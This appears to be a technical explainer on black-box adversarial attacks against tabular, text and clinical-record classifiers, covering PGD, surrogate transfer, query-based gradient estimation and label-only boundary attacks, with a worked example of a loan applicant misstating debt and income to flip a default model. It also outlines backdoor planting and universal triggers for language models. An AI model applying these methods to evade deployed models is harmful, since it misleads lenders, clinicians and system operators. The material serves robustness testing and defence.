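# Black-box adversarial attacks on tabular, text and clinical data

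## What are adversarial attacks, and what can the attacker see?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the input of a trained machine-learning model that makes the model give a wrong answer. The altered input is called an adversarial example if the model was right on the original. That condition is easy to forget when counting adversarial examples. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) points out that if a classifier is right 80% of the time, an attacker who accepts any wrong answer doesn't need to change the other 20% of inputs.

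*Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) gives the example of a bank customer's loan application in which the number of pets is altered. An invented table row for this customer might read: age 41, monthly income 2,900, existing debt 14,000, pets 0. The model refuses the loan, which is correct because this customer would default. The customer then changes the number of pets to 2, and the model grants the loan. The customer's ability to repay has not changed, so the correct answer is still a refusal.

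Text can have adversarial examples too. Suppose a classifier of patient feedback files "The ward was noisy but the nurses could not have been kinder" under praise, but files it under complaints when somebody replaces "kinder" with "nicer". The altered sentence is an adversarial example because it is still praise. If the new word were "ruder", the sentence would be a complaint, and the model would be correct to file it as one. An adversarial alteration must therefore leave the correct answer unchanged, a requirement researchers call label preservation.

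These attacks predate deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces them in its taxonomy to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, and then to two 2004 studies that showed adversarial examples for the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013, Christian Szegedy's group and Battista Biggio's group independently used gradients to build adversarial examples, and Szegedy's group showed that deep networks for image classification were vulnerable. Images remained the most common target because pixel values vary continuously and gradient methods apply to them directly. Text followed in 2017, when Jia and Liang added distracting sentences to the passages of reading-comprehension tests. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for short texts that mislead a model on almost any input. The pets example dates from the same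 year, and *Boundary on the Table* (2025) still describes attack research on structured data as more recent than the work on vision and language.

### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can use them to compute its gradient. For each number in the input, the gradient gives the rate at which the model's loss (a measure of how wrong the output is) changes as that number increases. A single backward pass through the network computes all these rates, so the attacker knows whether to raise or lower the value in each column of a row. NIST defines white-box access more broadly, to include the training data and training settings, and says the main reason to study it is to test a system against the worst case.

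Most outsiders have less than full access to the model. With score access, the attacker can't see the weights but can send inputs and read the probability of each possible answer. With label-only access, each query returns only the final decision. An attacker may also be unable to query the model at all, and must then work from information about it, such as its training data or a rough idea of its architecture.

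A typed decision model is a language model that returns probabilities for the answer options of a developer's question and writes no text. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) dates the first commercial one, TypeSafe's Jev, to 15 September 2026. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) explains that callers of Jev see those probabilities but not the weights or the logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities). An attacker who can call Jev therefore has score access.

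An example from *GLiDE* (2026) shows the difference between scores and labels. A parcel has arrived damaged, and the question is what the agent should do next. The desired output is refund 0.64, replace 0.21, escalate 0.11 and ask for more information 0.04. Suppose an attacker changes one word of the message and the probability of a refund drops to 0.58. An attacker who can see the scores learns that the change helped, keeps it and tries another. If the attacker sees only the label, it is "refund" both times, which shows only that changing that word was not enough to change the label.

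Real interfaces fall between these cases. Tang and Zheng's review of the first studies of Jev reports that Jev's probabilities come in steps of 0.01, so a change to the input that moves the underlying value by 0.001 usually won't show in the output. It also reports that 4 of 510 labels changed when one study repeated identical requests, so a single flipped label from such a model is weak evidence that an attack worked.

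The meanings of "white-box" and "black-box" vary too. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2021) applies "black-box" to an attacker who has the training data but cannot query the model. NIST has a middle category, gray-box, for attackers with partial knowledge, such as those who have data similar to the training data or who know the feature representation (the list of columns or codes that the model takes as input). It singles out finance and healthcare as fields where knowledge of the features matters. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, uses the same three categories. In the broad sense, a black-box attack uses nothing from the model beyond its outputs, and the term alone does not specify whether the attacker had scores, labels or someone's training set.

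Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained image classifiers to withstand attack, and found that they were harder to attack without access to their gradients, though still far from safe. On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, their model kept 46% accuracy against a white-box attacker, who can see the gradients, and 64% against attacks carried over from other models. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, accuracy was above 89% against the white-box attacker and above 95% against the carried-over attacks.

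A model that withstands white-box attacks may still fail against black-box ones. Some defences scramble the gradient without fixing the model's errors, an effect known as gradient masking. A white-box attack that follows the scrambled gradient then fails, while an attack that doesn't use the gradient may still succeed. Mahmood and colleagues tested nine published defences for image classifiers with attacks built on their own models, and seven of the nine improved security by less than 25% over an undefended network. They concluded that a defence needs both kinds of test, which seems right for tables and text as well, since the argument doesn't depend on pixels.

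### Doing without the gradient

Projected gradient descent (PGD) and the original universal triggers are both white-box methods. PGD takes small steps along the gradient and, after each step, moves the input back into the permitted set. To build universal triggers, Wallace and colleagues use the gradient to choose which word to put into the trigger next, and they state that they assume white-box access when they generate their attacks. An attack described as "black-box PGD" or a "black-box trigger" must therefore replace the gradient with something else, and there are three candidates.

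One method is to train a surrogate model, attack it with full access, and submit the resulting inputs to the hidden model, hoping that the attack transfers, meaning that it works on a model it wasn't made for. Mahmood and colleagues distinguish two ways to train the surrogate. The attacker can use the original data with its original labels, which requires no queries, or discard the labels and query the hidden model for new ones, so that the surrogate also copies its mistakes. Wallace and colleagues tested their triggers on a model they hadn't used in the search, and its accuracy also fell.

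Another way is to estimate the gradient from queries, which is how *Prior Convictions* (2018) frames the black-box problem. Suppose the attacker raises the income column by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the returned probability of default drops from 0.620 to 0.617. The slope in that column is then about −0.3. Doing this for every column gives an approximate gradient, which the attacker can use in PGD in place of the real one. The method is simple, but it needs more queries as the number of columns grows. It also works far better with scores than with labels, although NIST lists methods that estimate a gradient from labels alone by querying inputs close to the point where the decision changes.

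The last candidate uses a search instead of a gradient. Liu and colleagues keep a pool of short texts, make random word-level edits to them, query the model with each result and keep the texts that score best. NIST describes a random walk along the model's decision boundary for an attacker who sees only labels. Neither method is a form of PGD, so a study that uses one of them tests the model's robustness to that search rather than to PGD.

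### Targets and budgets

A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong answer, while an untargeted attack aims for any wrong answer. Suppose C(x) is the model's answer to input x, C\*(x) is the correct answer and x′ is the altered input. An untargeted attack succeeds when C(x′) ≠ C\*(x), and an attack with target t, where t differs from C\*(x), succeeds only when C(x′) = t. In the damaged parcel example, an untargeted attacker needs any answer other than a refund, while a targeted attacker might need "escalate".

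Untargeted success is easier to achieve than targeted success. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as roughly equivalent to running the targeted attack for every wrong answer and keeping the successful result closest to the original input. They report targeted success against a wrong answer chosen at random, against the easiest one and against the hardest. Many clinical models have only two possible answers, such as whether or not a patient will return within 30 days, so there is only one wrong answer and all of these measures coincide. The direction of the error still matters, because making a high-risk patient look low-risk causes a different harm from making a low-risk patient look high-risk, and a single combined success rate doesn't show which of them the attack achieves.

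Success also means little without a limit on the alteration. An attacker who may change everything can simply hand in another person's row. Mądry and colleagues therefore begin by fixing, for each input, a set of allowed perturbations. Its size is the perturbation budget, usually a maximum distance between x and x′, and three distances dominate the literature:

- L-infinity (L∞) is the largest change to any single number.
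- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square the changes, add them up, take the square root.
- L0 is the count of numbers that changed, whatever the size of the change.

Here is a row of two numbers, (0.50, 0.20), and two ways of altering it.

| Altered row | Changes | L∞ | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.56, 0.28) | 0.06 and 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 2 |
| (0.50, 0.30) | 0 and 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |

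Suppose an attacker can change the record (0.50, 0.20) to either (0.56, 0.28) or (0.50, 0.30). Both changes have the same L2 distance, 0.10. An L∞ budget of 0.09, which limits the change to any single feature, allows only the first. An L0 budget of 1, which limits the number of features changed, allows only the second. Robustness figures under different distances therefore measure resistance to different sets of changes, even when the budgets look alike.

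For images, these distances approximate what a person would notice, though Carlini and Wagner concede that none of them does so perfectly. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) argues that imperceptibility is ill-defined for tables and may be irrelevant, and that the limit should be what the changes cost the attacker. For the loan applicant, claiming two pets costs nothing while claiming a higher income may require a forged payslip, yet both changes can have the same length after scaling. This approach requires someone to estimate the cost of changing each column, and the results depend on how accurate those estimates are.

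### How rows, texts and patient records reach the model

A budget applies to the numbers the model receives, and those numbers depend on how the data is encoded. Numeric columns are usually left as they are or rescaled to a common range. One-hot encoding turns a column of categories into several columns of zeros and ones, with a single 1 marking the row's category. For example, a housing status column with the values rent, own and other becomes three columns, and [0, 1, 0] means "own".

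*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) notes that changing a one-hot encoded category, such as from [0, 1, 0] to [1, 0, 0], always produces the same large L2 distance, √2 (about 1.41). An L2 budget of 0.10 rules out every change of category. A budget of √2 allows one, but it also allows an income column scaled from 0 to 1 to move from its lowest value to its highest, so no single L2 budget suits both categorical and numerical columns.

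Text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a place in a fixed vocabulary, so it too starts out as a one-hot vector, though a very long one. The model then replaces that vector with an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that it learned in training. Gradients exist for the embeddings, but an attacker who moves an embedding a short way along the gradient generally lands on a point that doesn't correspond to any word, so Wallace and colleagues could not use the image methods unchanged.

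Budgets for text therefore limit the number of edits or added tokens. Liu and colleagues allow at most 32 added tokens and forbid any word that names the subject of the developer's question. The second rule is meant to preserve the label, because a token limit alone can't. For example, inserting "not" adds only one word but can reverse the correct answer.

An electronic health record (EHR) stores a patient's history of visits, diagnosis and drug codes, measurements and notes. Its coded part is a sequence of visits, each containing a set of codes, many of them from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). A visit in March might contain E11.9 (type 2 diabetes) and I10 (high blood pressure), and a visit in June might contain I10 and N18.3 (chronic kidney disease, stage 3). The order of the visits carries information, but the order of the codes within a visit generally doesn't. A common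 encoding represents each visit as a vector with one entry for every code in the vocabulary, set to 1 if the code occurs in that visit and 0 otherwise. Many models then turn the codes into embeddings, add these up within each visit, and process the visits in sequence.

Adding a code to a visit changes one entry in the visit's vector from 0 to 1, and exchanging one code for another changes two entries. Every such edit has an L∞ distance of 1, so an L∞ budget can't limit how many codes an attacker changes. The natural measure is the number of changed codes. It is also harder to judge whether an edit preserves the correct label than it is for a film review. If an added code for kidney disease is false, the model's prediction arguably should not change, but if the code were true, it could be a good reason for a different prognosis.

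### Universal triggers and backdoor triggers

All the attacks described so far happen at test time, when the model is already trained and the attacker changes only its input. NIST calls these evasion attacks. Researchers who study backdoors also use the word "trigger", but with a different meaning.

To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds training records that contain a chosen pattern, such as an unusual value in one column, and typically a false label. The model learns to associate the pattern with that label. When the attacker later adds the same pattern to a new input, the model predicts the false label. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data, though an attacker who controls the training code can also plant a backdoor.

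A universal trigger is a short text that pushes a model to a wrong answer when added to many different inputs, without the attacker tampering with the model's training. Wallace and colleagues found that some of their triggers matched known biases in the training set, regularities that let a model predict the label without using the sentence's meaning. Retraining on clean data should remove a backdoor, but it would do little against a universal trigger because the weakness came from clean data in the first place. Clinical papers use "trigger" in both senses, and the quickest way to tell which one is meant is to check whether the attacker altered any training records.

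## How does projected gradient descent work, and how can it reach a hidden model?

PGD searches for the permitted input on which a model's loss is highest. It starts at the original input x and repeats one update. For an L∞ budget, Mądry and colleagues write the update as

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇L(θ, xₜ, y) ) )

- xₜ is the altered input after t steps, so x₀ = x if the search starts at the original.
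- L(θ, xₜ, y) is the loss of the model with weights θ on that input, when the correct answer is y.
- ∇L is the gradient of the loss, with one slope for each number in the input.
- sign turns each slope into +1, −1 or 0, which keeps its direction and drops its size.
- α is the step size, the distance each number moves in one step.
- Π is the projection, which moves the result to the nearest permitted input.

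Projected gradient descent is called "descent" even though it raises the loss, because the attack is treated as descent on the negative of the loss.

The projection depends on the distance that defines the budget ε. With L∞, the permitted inputs form a box around x, and the attacker can project each number separately. The attacker lowers any number above xᵢ + ε to xᵢ + ε, raises any number below xᵢ − ε to xᵢ − ε, and leaves the rest unchanged.

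With L2, the permitted inputs form a ball around x. The nearest permitted point to a point z outside the ball lies on the straight line from z to the centre, so the projection keeps the direction of the change and shortens it to length ε:

Π(z) = x + ε · (z − x) / ‖z − x‖₂

Here ‖z − x‖₂ is the L2 length of the change. The attacker also computes the step differently, dividing the gradient by its length instead of taking signs. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive both steps from the same argument that if the loss were linear, these would be the most damaging changes within each budget. They also keep every number within a range, such as 0 to 255 for a pixel. These limits don't return a category value between 0 and 1 to either 0 or 1, or an altered embedding to a real word, so the method needs further changes for tables and text.

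### A worked example

Take an invented lender whose model predicts default from two columns, existing debt x₁ and income x₂, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

p = sigmoid(2x₁ − x₂ − 0.1)

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), turns any score s into a default probability p. The lender refuses the loan when p is above 0.5. An applicant with the row (0.3, 0.2) has a score of 0.3 and a default probability of 0.574, so the lender refuses. Suppose the applicant would default, so the refusal is correct. The applicant now misstates both columns, with an L∞ budget of 0.2 and a step size of 0.1.

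Since the correct answer is "default", the loss is −ln p, and its gradient is (p − 1) · (2, −1). At the starting point, the gradient is (−0.85, 0.43), so its signs are (−1, +1). The attack therefore lowers the applicant's stated debt and raises the stated income.

| | Debt x₁ | Income x₂ | Probability of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.574 |
| After step 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.500 |
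| After step 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.426 |
| Step 3, before projection | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.354 |
| Step 3, after projection | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.426 |

The first step takes the row exactly to the threshold, and the second takes it across, so the lender grants the loan. The third step would bring the total change in each column to 0.3. The projection cuts both changes back to 0.2, and the row returns to (0.1, 0.4). Further steps would end in the same corner of the box.

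This corner is out of reach with an L2 budget of 0.2, because it lies 0.283 from the start. PGD with L2 steps ends at about (0.121, 0.289) instead, where p is 0.463. It changes debt twice as much as income because the weight on debt is twice as large.

### One step or many

PGD is an extension of an older attack. In the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, the attacker spends the whole budget in one step:

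x′ = x + ε · sign( ∇L(θ, x, y) )

FGSM is PGD with a single step of size ε. For the loan applicant, that step leads to (0.1, 0.4), so the extra steps of PGD gain nothing. The lender's model is a logistic regression, and Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM finds the most damaging point in the box for such models. Their own logistic regression had an error rate of 1.6% when distinguishing handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised it to 99%.

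The attack moves the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For the lender, that is 0.2 × (2 + 1) = 0.6, enough to take the score from 0.3 to −0.3. With n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, the score moves by εmn. An attack on a 784-pixel image can therefore combine hundreds of tiny changes, while an attack on a row with ten columns can combine only ten, so we should expect attacks on rows to need larger changes per column than attacks on images need per pixel.

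A neural network's gradient changes as the input moves, so a single long step can overshoot the point where the loss is highest. PGD takes short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry and colleagues compared the two attacks on their hardened CIFAR10 model, which classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. FGSM reduced its accuracy to 56.1%, 7 steps of PGD reduced it to 50.0%, and 20 steps reduced it to 46%, their white-box figure. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the model's robust accuracy by ten percentage points.

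The number and size of the steps also matter. On MNIST, the attack took 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3, and on CIFAR10 it took steps of 2 within a budget of 8. In both cases the steps add up to more than the budget, so the attack can reach the edge of the permitted set. If the steps were too few or too small, the attack would stop short of the edge and make the model look stronger than it is.

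### Random restarts

PGD can also stop at a local maximum, where every small move lowers the loss even though the loss is higher elsewhere in the box. Attackers usually run it several times from random points within the budget and keep the best result. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) explains that restarts let an attack explore more of the input space and help especially against models trained for robustness. On Mądry and colleagues' hardened MNIST model, PGD with 40 steps left 93.2% accuracy after one run and 90.4% after 20 runs.

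"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports running PGD from 100,000 random starting points for some images. The runs ended at many different maxima, but the loss was nearly the same at each. The paper takes this as evidence that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, so a model robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. This is a conjecture, and the paper acknowledges that isolated higher maxima could exist. The conjecture also assumes that the gradient is informative, which is not true when a defence masks it.

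For the lender's model, restarts are useless because there is only one maximum in the box.

### Running PGD on a surrogate

Against a hidden model, the attacker has to run PGD on estimated gradients or on a surrogate. The loan example shows how good the surrogate has to be.

Suppose the applicant gets some old loan records and trains the surrogate sigmoid(x₁ − x₂ + 0.1). Its weights differ from the lender's but have the same signs, so PGD on the surrogate makes the same moves and ends at (0.1, 0.4). The attack transfers to the lender's model, which gives 0.426 at that point, even though the surrogate is a poor copy.

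Now suppose people with higher incomes happened to default more often in the old records, and training produced the surrogate sigmoid(x₁ + x₂ − 0.4). It also classifies the original row correctly, with a default probability of 0.525. But its weight on income has the wrong sign, so PGD lowers both columns and ends at (0.1, 0.0). The surrogate's probability drops to 0.426, so the attack appears to have worked. The lender's model still gives 0.525, so the lender refuses the loan, and the applicant could not have predicted this from the surrogate's output.

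An attacker without suitable records can build the training set from the target's own answers. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this with label-only access:

1. Collect a small set of inputs of the right kind.
2. Choose an architecture that suits them.
3. Query the target for the label of each input.
4. Train the surrogate on these labels.
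5. Add a shifted copy of each input, moved a short way along the signs of the surrogate's gradient, and return to step 3.

The shifted copies show where the target's answer changes, which is what the surrogate has to learn. When Papernot and colleagues added random noise instead, the surrogates failed to learn. Each round doubles the set, so 100 digits become 6,400 after six rounds.

The main target was a digit classifier with about 95% accuracy, hosted by MetaMind, an online service that trained models on data its users uploaded. A surrogate whose training started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad reached only 67% accuracy on test digits, but the target misclassified 78.7% of the adversarial images made with it. A surrogate that started from 150 test images reached 81.2% accuracy, and the target misclassified 84.2% of its adversarial images. An attacker can therefore succeed with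 a surrogate far less accurate than the target, as long as the two models have similar decision boundaries.

After 800 queries, attacks made on logistic regression surrogates also misled models hosted by Amazon and Google, at rates of 96.2% and 88.9%. Those rates include digits that the hosted models would have misread anyway, since both were about 92% accurate. Amazon's model was also a logistic regression, like the surrogates. The results are good evidence that surrogate training works, but they don't show how well PGD transfers, because all the attacks used FGSM, with a budget of 0.3 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1.

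Papernot and colleagues also showed why masking a gradient doesn't stop transfer. They trained a digit classifier to resist FGSM with a budget of 0.15, then attacked it with a budget of 0.3. FGSM succeeded on 10.1% of images when it used the classifier's own gradient and on 38.5% when it used a surrogate's. The surrogate had learned where the classifier's answers change without learning its flattened gradient. When they trained the classifier against a budget of 0.3, both attacks succeeded on about 1% of images.

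### Why attacks transfer

Demontis and colleagues derived a formula for how much a transferred attack raises the target's loss. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss and φ the angle between that gradient and the surrogate's. For an attack with L2 budget ε, and treating the loss as a straight slope,

increase in the target's loss ≈ ε · ‖g‖₂ · cos φ

A direct attack on the target has cos φ = 1, so the cosine gives the share of a direct attack's effect that survives the transfer. In the loan example, this holds exactly for the drop in the lender's score. With an L2 budget of 0.2, a direct attack lowers the score by 0.447. An attack built on the surrogate with the right signs lowers it by 0.424, or 95% of the direct effect, and one built on the surrogate with the wrong sign lowers it by 0.141, or 32%. These percentages match the cosines, which are 0.95 and 0.32.

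The formula also contains the length of g, which does not depend on the surrogate. A target whose output reacts strongly to small changes in its input is therefore easier to attack from any surrogate than a smoother target.

Demontis and colleagues tested this on images of 8s and 9s. They trained the targets and the surrogates on separate sets of 5,900 images, without querying the targets. The more closely a surrogate's gradients aligned with the target's, the closer the transferred attack came to matching the direct one. Simple surrogates, with a penalty that kept their weights small, transferred better on average than complex ones trained with the same algorithm. The loss of a complex surrogate has bumps that depend on its particular training sample, and PGD may climb one that the target doesn't have. Surrogates trained on only a fifth of the data worked almost as well, which is the study's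 most useful result for an attacker who has a small sample of similar records and can't query the target.

They also recommend using the whole budget instead of stopping as soon as the surrogate's answer changes. In the loan example, one step puts both the right-signed surrogate and the lender's model exactly at 0.5, where any slight difference between them could decide the result. A second step provides some margin.

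Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that separately trained models can have similar gradients because models trained on the same task pick up the same predictive patterns from the data and so learn similar functions. In the loan example, any sensible model will learn that debt raises the risk of default and income lowers it, and the L∞ attack uses only the signs of these effects. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that when a simple linear classifier and a deep network both misclassified the same altered digit, the linear classifier chose the deep network's wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

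Their account also held that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly around each input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts this claim, finding that networks bend more along the FGSM direction than along random directions. Transfer requires only that a change that raises one model's loss tends to raise the other's, whether or not the models are nearly linear. Demontis and colleagues measured this tendency directly.

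### What weakens transfer

Attacks transfer less well when the surrogate's gradient points in a different direction from the target's, and a difference in model type is a likely cause. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that neural networks and logistic regression could serve as surrogates for every type of model it studied except decision trees. A tree's output changes in jumps, so a smooth surrogate copies it badly. In Papernot and colleagues' tests, neural surrogates matched the predictions of a decision tree on 63% of test digits, compared with 78% to 82% for the other types of model.

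Trees can still be misled, though. Demontis and colleagues found that attacks built on most other models easily misled random forests, which combine many trees, on images of digits. One tree checked whether a pixel was above 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An L2 attack changes nearly every number a little, so it is likely to cross a threshold like this in every tree. The forests were much more robust on Android malware data, where the attack could add at most 30 of 5,000 yes-or-no features.

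How the copy used to make the attack images was trained also affects how well they transfer. Mądry and colleagues' hardened CIFAR10 model kept 64% accuracy against images made on a second hardened copy, but 86.0% against images made on an ordinary copy, barely less than on unaltered images. Both copies had the same architecture, so a tester who used only the ordinary one would have concluded that the model was almost immune to transferred attacks.

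Preprocessing can make an attack fail even when the models agree. If the lender sorts income into bands before scoring, a change within one band never reaches the model.

Research since 2025 has changed this picture in several ways. Papernot and colleagues had concluded that the surrogate's architecture made little difference, but they compared neural networks of broadly similar kinds. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, made their attacks on a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and tested them on other architectures, including a vision transformer, a design that came later. They included the iterative form of FGSM, which is PGD without a random start:

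| Attack on ResNet-50 | Success on ResNet-50 | Success on VGG-16 (convolutional) | Success on a vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| PGD without random start, ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| The same with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| The same with momentum and variance tuning | 99.6% | 70.8% | 31.9% |

The ten-step attack is nearly perfect on its own surrogate but transfers worse than a single-step attack, because it overfits to details that only the surrogate has. Momentum adds a fraction of the earlier gradients to each new one, so a direction that persists over several steps has more influence than one that appears only briefly. Variance tuning also uses gradients at nearby points. Running plain PGD on one surrogate is therefore a weak robustness test by current standards.

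*Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) found the same overfitting with malware data, using a neural network as the surrogate and a random forest as the target. It divided the success rate on the target by the success rate on the surrogate, and this ratio was on average 19.4% higher for FGSM than for PGD. A low success rate on the surrogate raises the ratio, but with a budget of 0.01 FGSM also had a higher success rate on the random forest, 18.9% against 16.0%. However, PGD transferred slightly better than FGSM between Mądry and colleagues' two hardened copies of a CIFAR10 model.

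*Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) tested attacks against language models that classify network traffic. Attacks made on logistic regression, a simple surrogate, succeeded about as often as attacks made on boosted trees.

In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, the largest of the recent comparisons, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) separated factors that earlier studies had mixed together. They trained 60 detectors of manipulated images, using six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets, and tested attacks between all of them. A shared architecture, shared pretraining and shared training data each made transfer more likely, but how much each mattered depended on the attack. With AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes a form of PGD, a shared architecture raised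 the success rate by 22 percentage points. With an attack designed to survive small rotations, shifts and noise, shared pretraining raised it by 21 points and shared training data by 19.

Averaged over all surrogates, AutoAttack succeeded on 7.2% of images and the other attack on 19.5%. Mamede and colleagues also counted an image as a success if any surrogate and either attack produced a version that misled the target. By that measure, the rate was 64.5% even after excluding surrogates that had the target's architecture or its full set of manipulated training images. An attacker who can submit only one version has to guess which surrogate to use and will usually do worse, but one who can submit many comes closer to 64.5%.

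Tests with a single surrogate can also overestimate how well an attack method transfers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that this can happen in the common setup, where the surrogate is one undefended ResNet-50, because changing the surrogate can by itself produce high success rates. A transfer rate is hard to interpret unless the study names the surrogate, describes its training data and reports how many other surrogates the researchers tried.

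## How many queries does an attack need?

An attacker who queries the hidden model directly doesn't depend on transfer, but may need many queries. A simple attack on a 20-column table takes 1,600 queries, while an attack on an image classifier that returns only labels can take more than a million.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

In the earlier income example, the attacker estimated a slope by raising one column slightly. The method of central differences moves each number both up and down:

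ĝᵢ = ( f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

- f is the returned score, or a loss that the attacker computes from it.
- eᵢ has a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else, so only the i-th number changes.
- h is the small distance by which that number moves.

The lender's model is again p = sigmoid(2x₁ − x₂ − 0.1), the applicant's row is (0.3, 0.2), and h = 0.01. The probability of default is 0.5793 when the debt is 0.31 and 0.5695 when it is 0.29, so the estimated slope for debt is 0.49. The same calculation gives −0.24 for income. Both signs are correct, so PGD makes the same moves as it would with the true gradient, using four queries per step.

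With d numbers in the input, each step costs 2d queries:

| Input | d | Queries for one step | Queries for 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table row with 20 numeric columns | 20 | 40 | 1,600 |
| Colour image, 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 301,056 | 12,042,240 |

A single step on the image takes 188 times as many queries as the whole attack on the table row. Moving each number in only one direction would reduce the queries per step to d + 1, but the estimates would be less accurate.

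For images, the attacker therefore has to avoid measuring every slope. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), a black-box version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, does this with zeroth-order optimisation, which uses a function's values but not its gradient. In each round it picks 128 numbers at random, estimates their slopes with 256 queries and updates only those numbers. It can also look for a coarse pattern of 32 × 32 pixels and enlarge it to fit the image, which leaves far fewer numbers to adjust.

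Against Inception-v3, which sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, the ZOO attack changed the answer for 88.9% of 150 images within 1,500 rounds, or 384,000 queries, per image. A targeted attack on one image chosen for its difficulty first succeeded in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries.

Natural evolution strategies (NES) need fewer queries because they measure slopes along random directions that change all the numbers at once:

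g = (1 / 2nσ) · Σᵢ uᵢ · ( P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ) )

Here P is the probability of the class the attacker is interested in, each uᵢ is a random direction, n is the number of directions and σ is a small distance. Directions that change the probability a lot get a large weight in the sum. Each step takes 2n queries, however many numbers the input has, although a small n gives a rough estimate. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) used the sign of this estimate in the ordinary PGD update, so its attack is black-box PGD in the strict sense. NES saves queries on images by using far fewer directions than there are pixels. It would save few on a 20-column table, where 40 queries are enough to measure the slope for every column.

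Ilyas and colleagues also measured how the cost rises as the answers reveal less. They ran targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with an L∞ budget of 0.05:

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top class only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The last row is based on 100 images and the others on 1,000. The label-only attack starts from an image of the target class. Because the model returns no score, the attack estimates a substitute by adding random noise to the current image many times and counting how often the target label comes back. Each estimate takes many queries, whereas a real score takes one.

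### Working from labels alone

A label shows which side of the decision boundary an input is on, but not how far away the boundary is. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, therefore reversed the order of PGD. Their Boundary Attack begins with a large change that already produces a wrong answer, and then makes the change smaller:

1. Start from any input that gets a wrong answer, such as random noise.
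2. Take a small random step sideways, which keeps the distance from the original the same, and query the result.
3. If the answer is still wrong, take a small step towards the original and query again.
4. Keep the new point if the answer is still wrong. Otherwise, return to the last point that worked.
5. Repeat until the steps towards the original have shrunk to almost nothing.

The Boundary Attack adjusts its step size so that about half of its sideways steps keep the wrong answer, as would happen if the boundary were nearly flat. On a ResNet-50, it took an average of 1.2 million queries to finish, while DeepFool, a white-box attack, needed 7 predictions and 37 gradient computations. The Boundary Attack can stop much earlier if the change only has to be hard to see. In one targeted example, about 10,000 queries were enough to produce a picture that people clearly see as a cat but the model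 still classified as a Dalmatian.

The Boundary Attack learns little from its failed steps. HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, introduced, uses the failures too, because they also show where the boundary lies. Each round t has three stages:

1. Search the line between the original and the current wrong-answer point, halving the interval each time, until the point is almost on the boundary.
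2. Move that point a tiny distance δ in B random directions u₁, …, u_B, and query each result. Let φ be +1 if the answer is wrong and −1 if it is correct. The average (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b estimates the direction that leads away from the correct answer most directly.
3. Take a step in that direction, with a length equal to the current distance from the original divided by √t. Halve the step until the answer is wrong, then begin the next round.

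Suppose the loan applicant sees only "granted" or "refused", and knows that the lender grants a loan to the row (0.1, 0.8). The line from that row to the applicant's own, (0.3, 0.2), crosses the boundary at (0.24, 0.38), at an L2 distance of 0.190 from the applicant's row. Random moves from that point succeed more often when they lower debt or raise income, and debt has twice the influence. If the direction estimated from these moves is exact, one step in that direction and a search back toward the applicant's row reach (0.205, 0.310), at a distance of 0.145. The nearest point on the boundary is (0.18, 0.26), at a distance of 0.134, so one round removes most of the excess distance.

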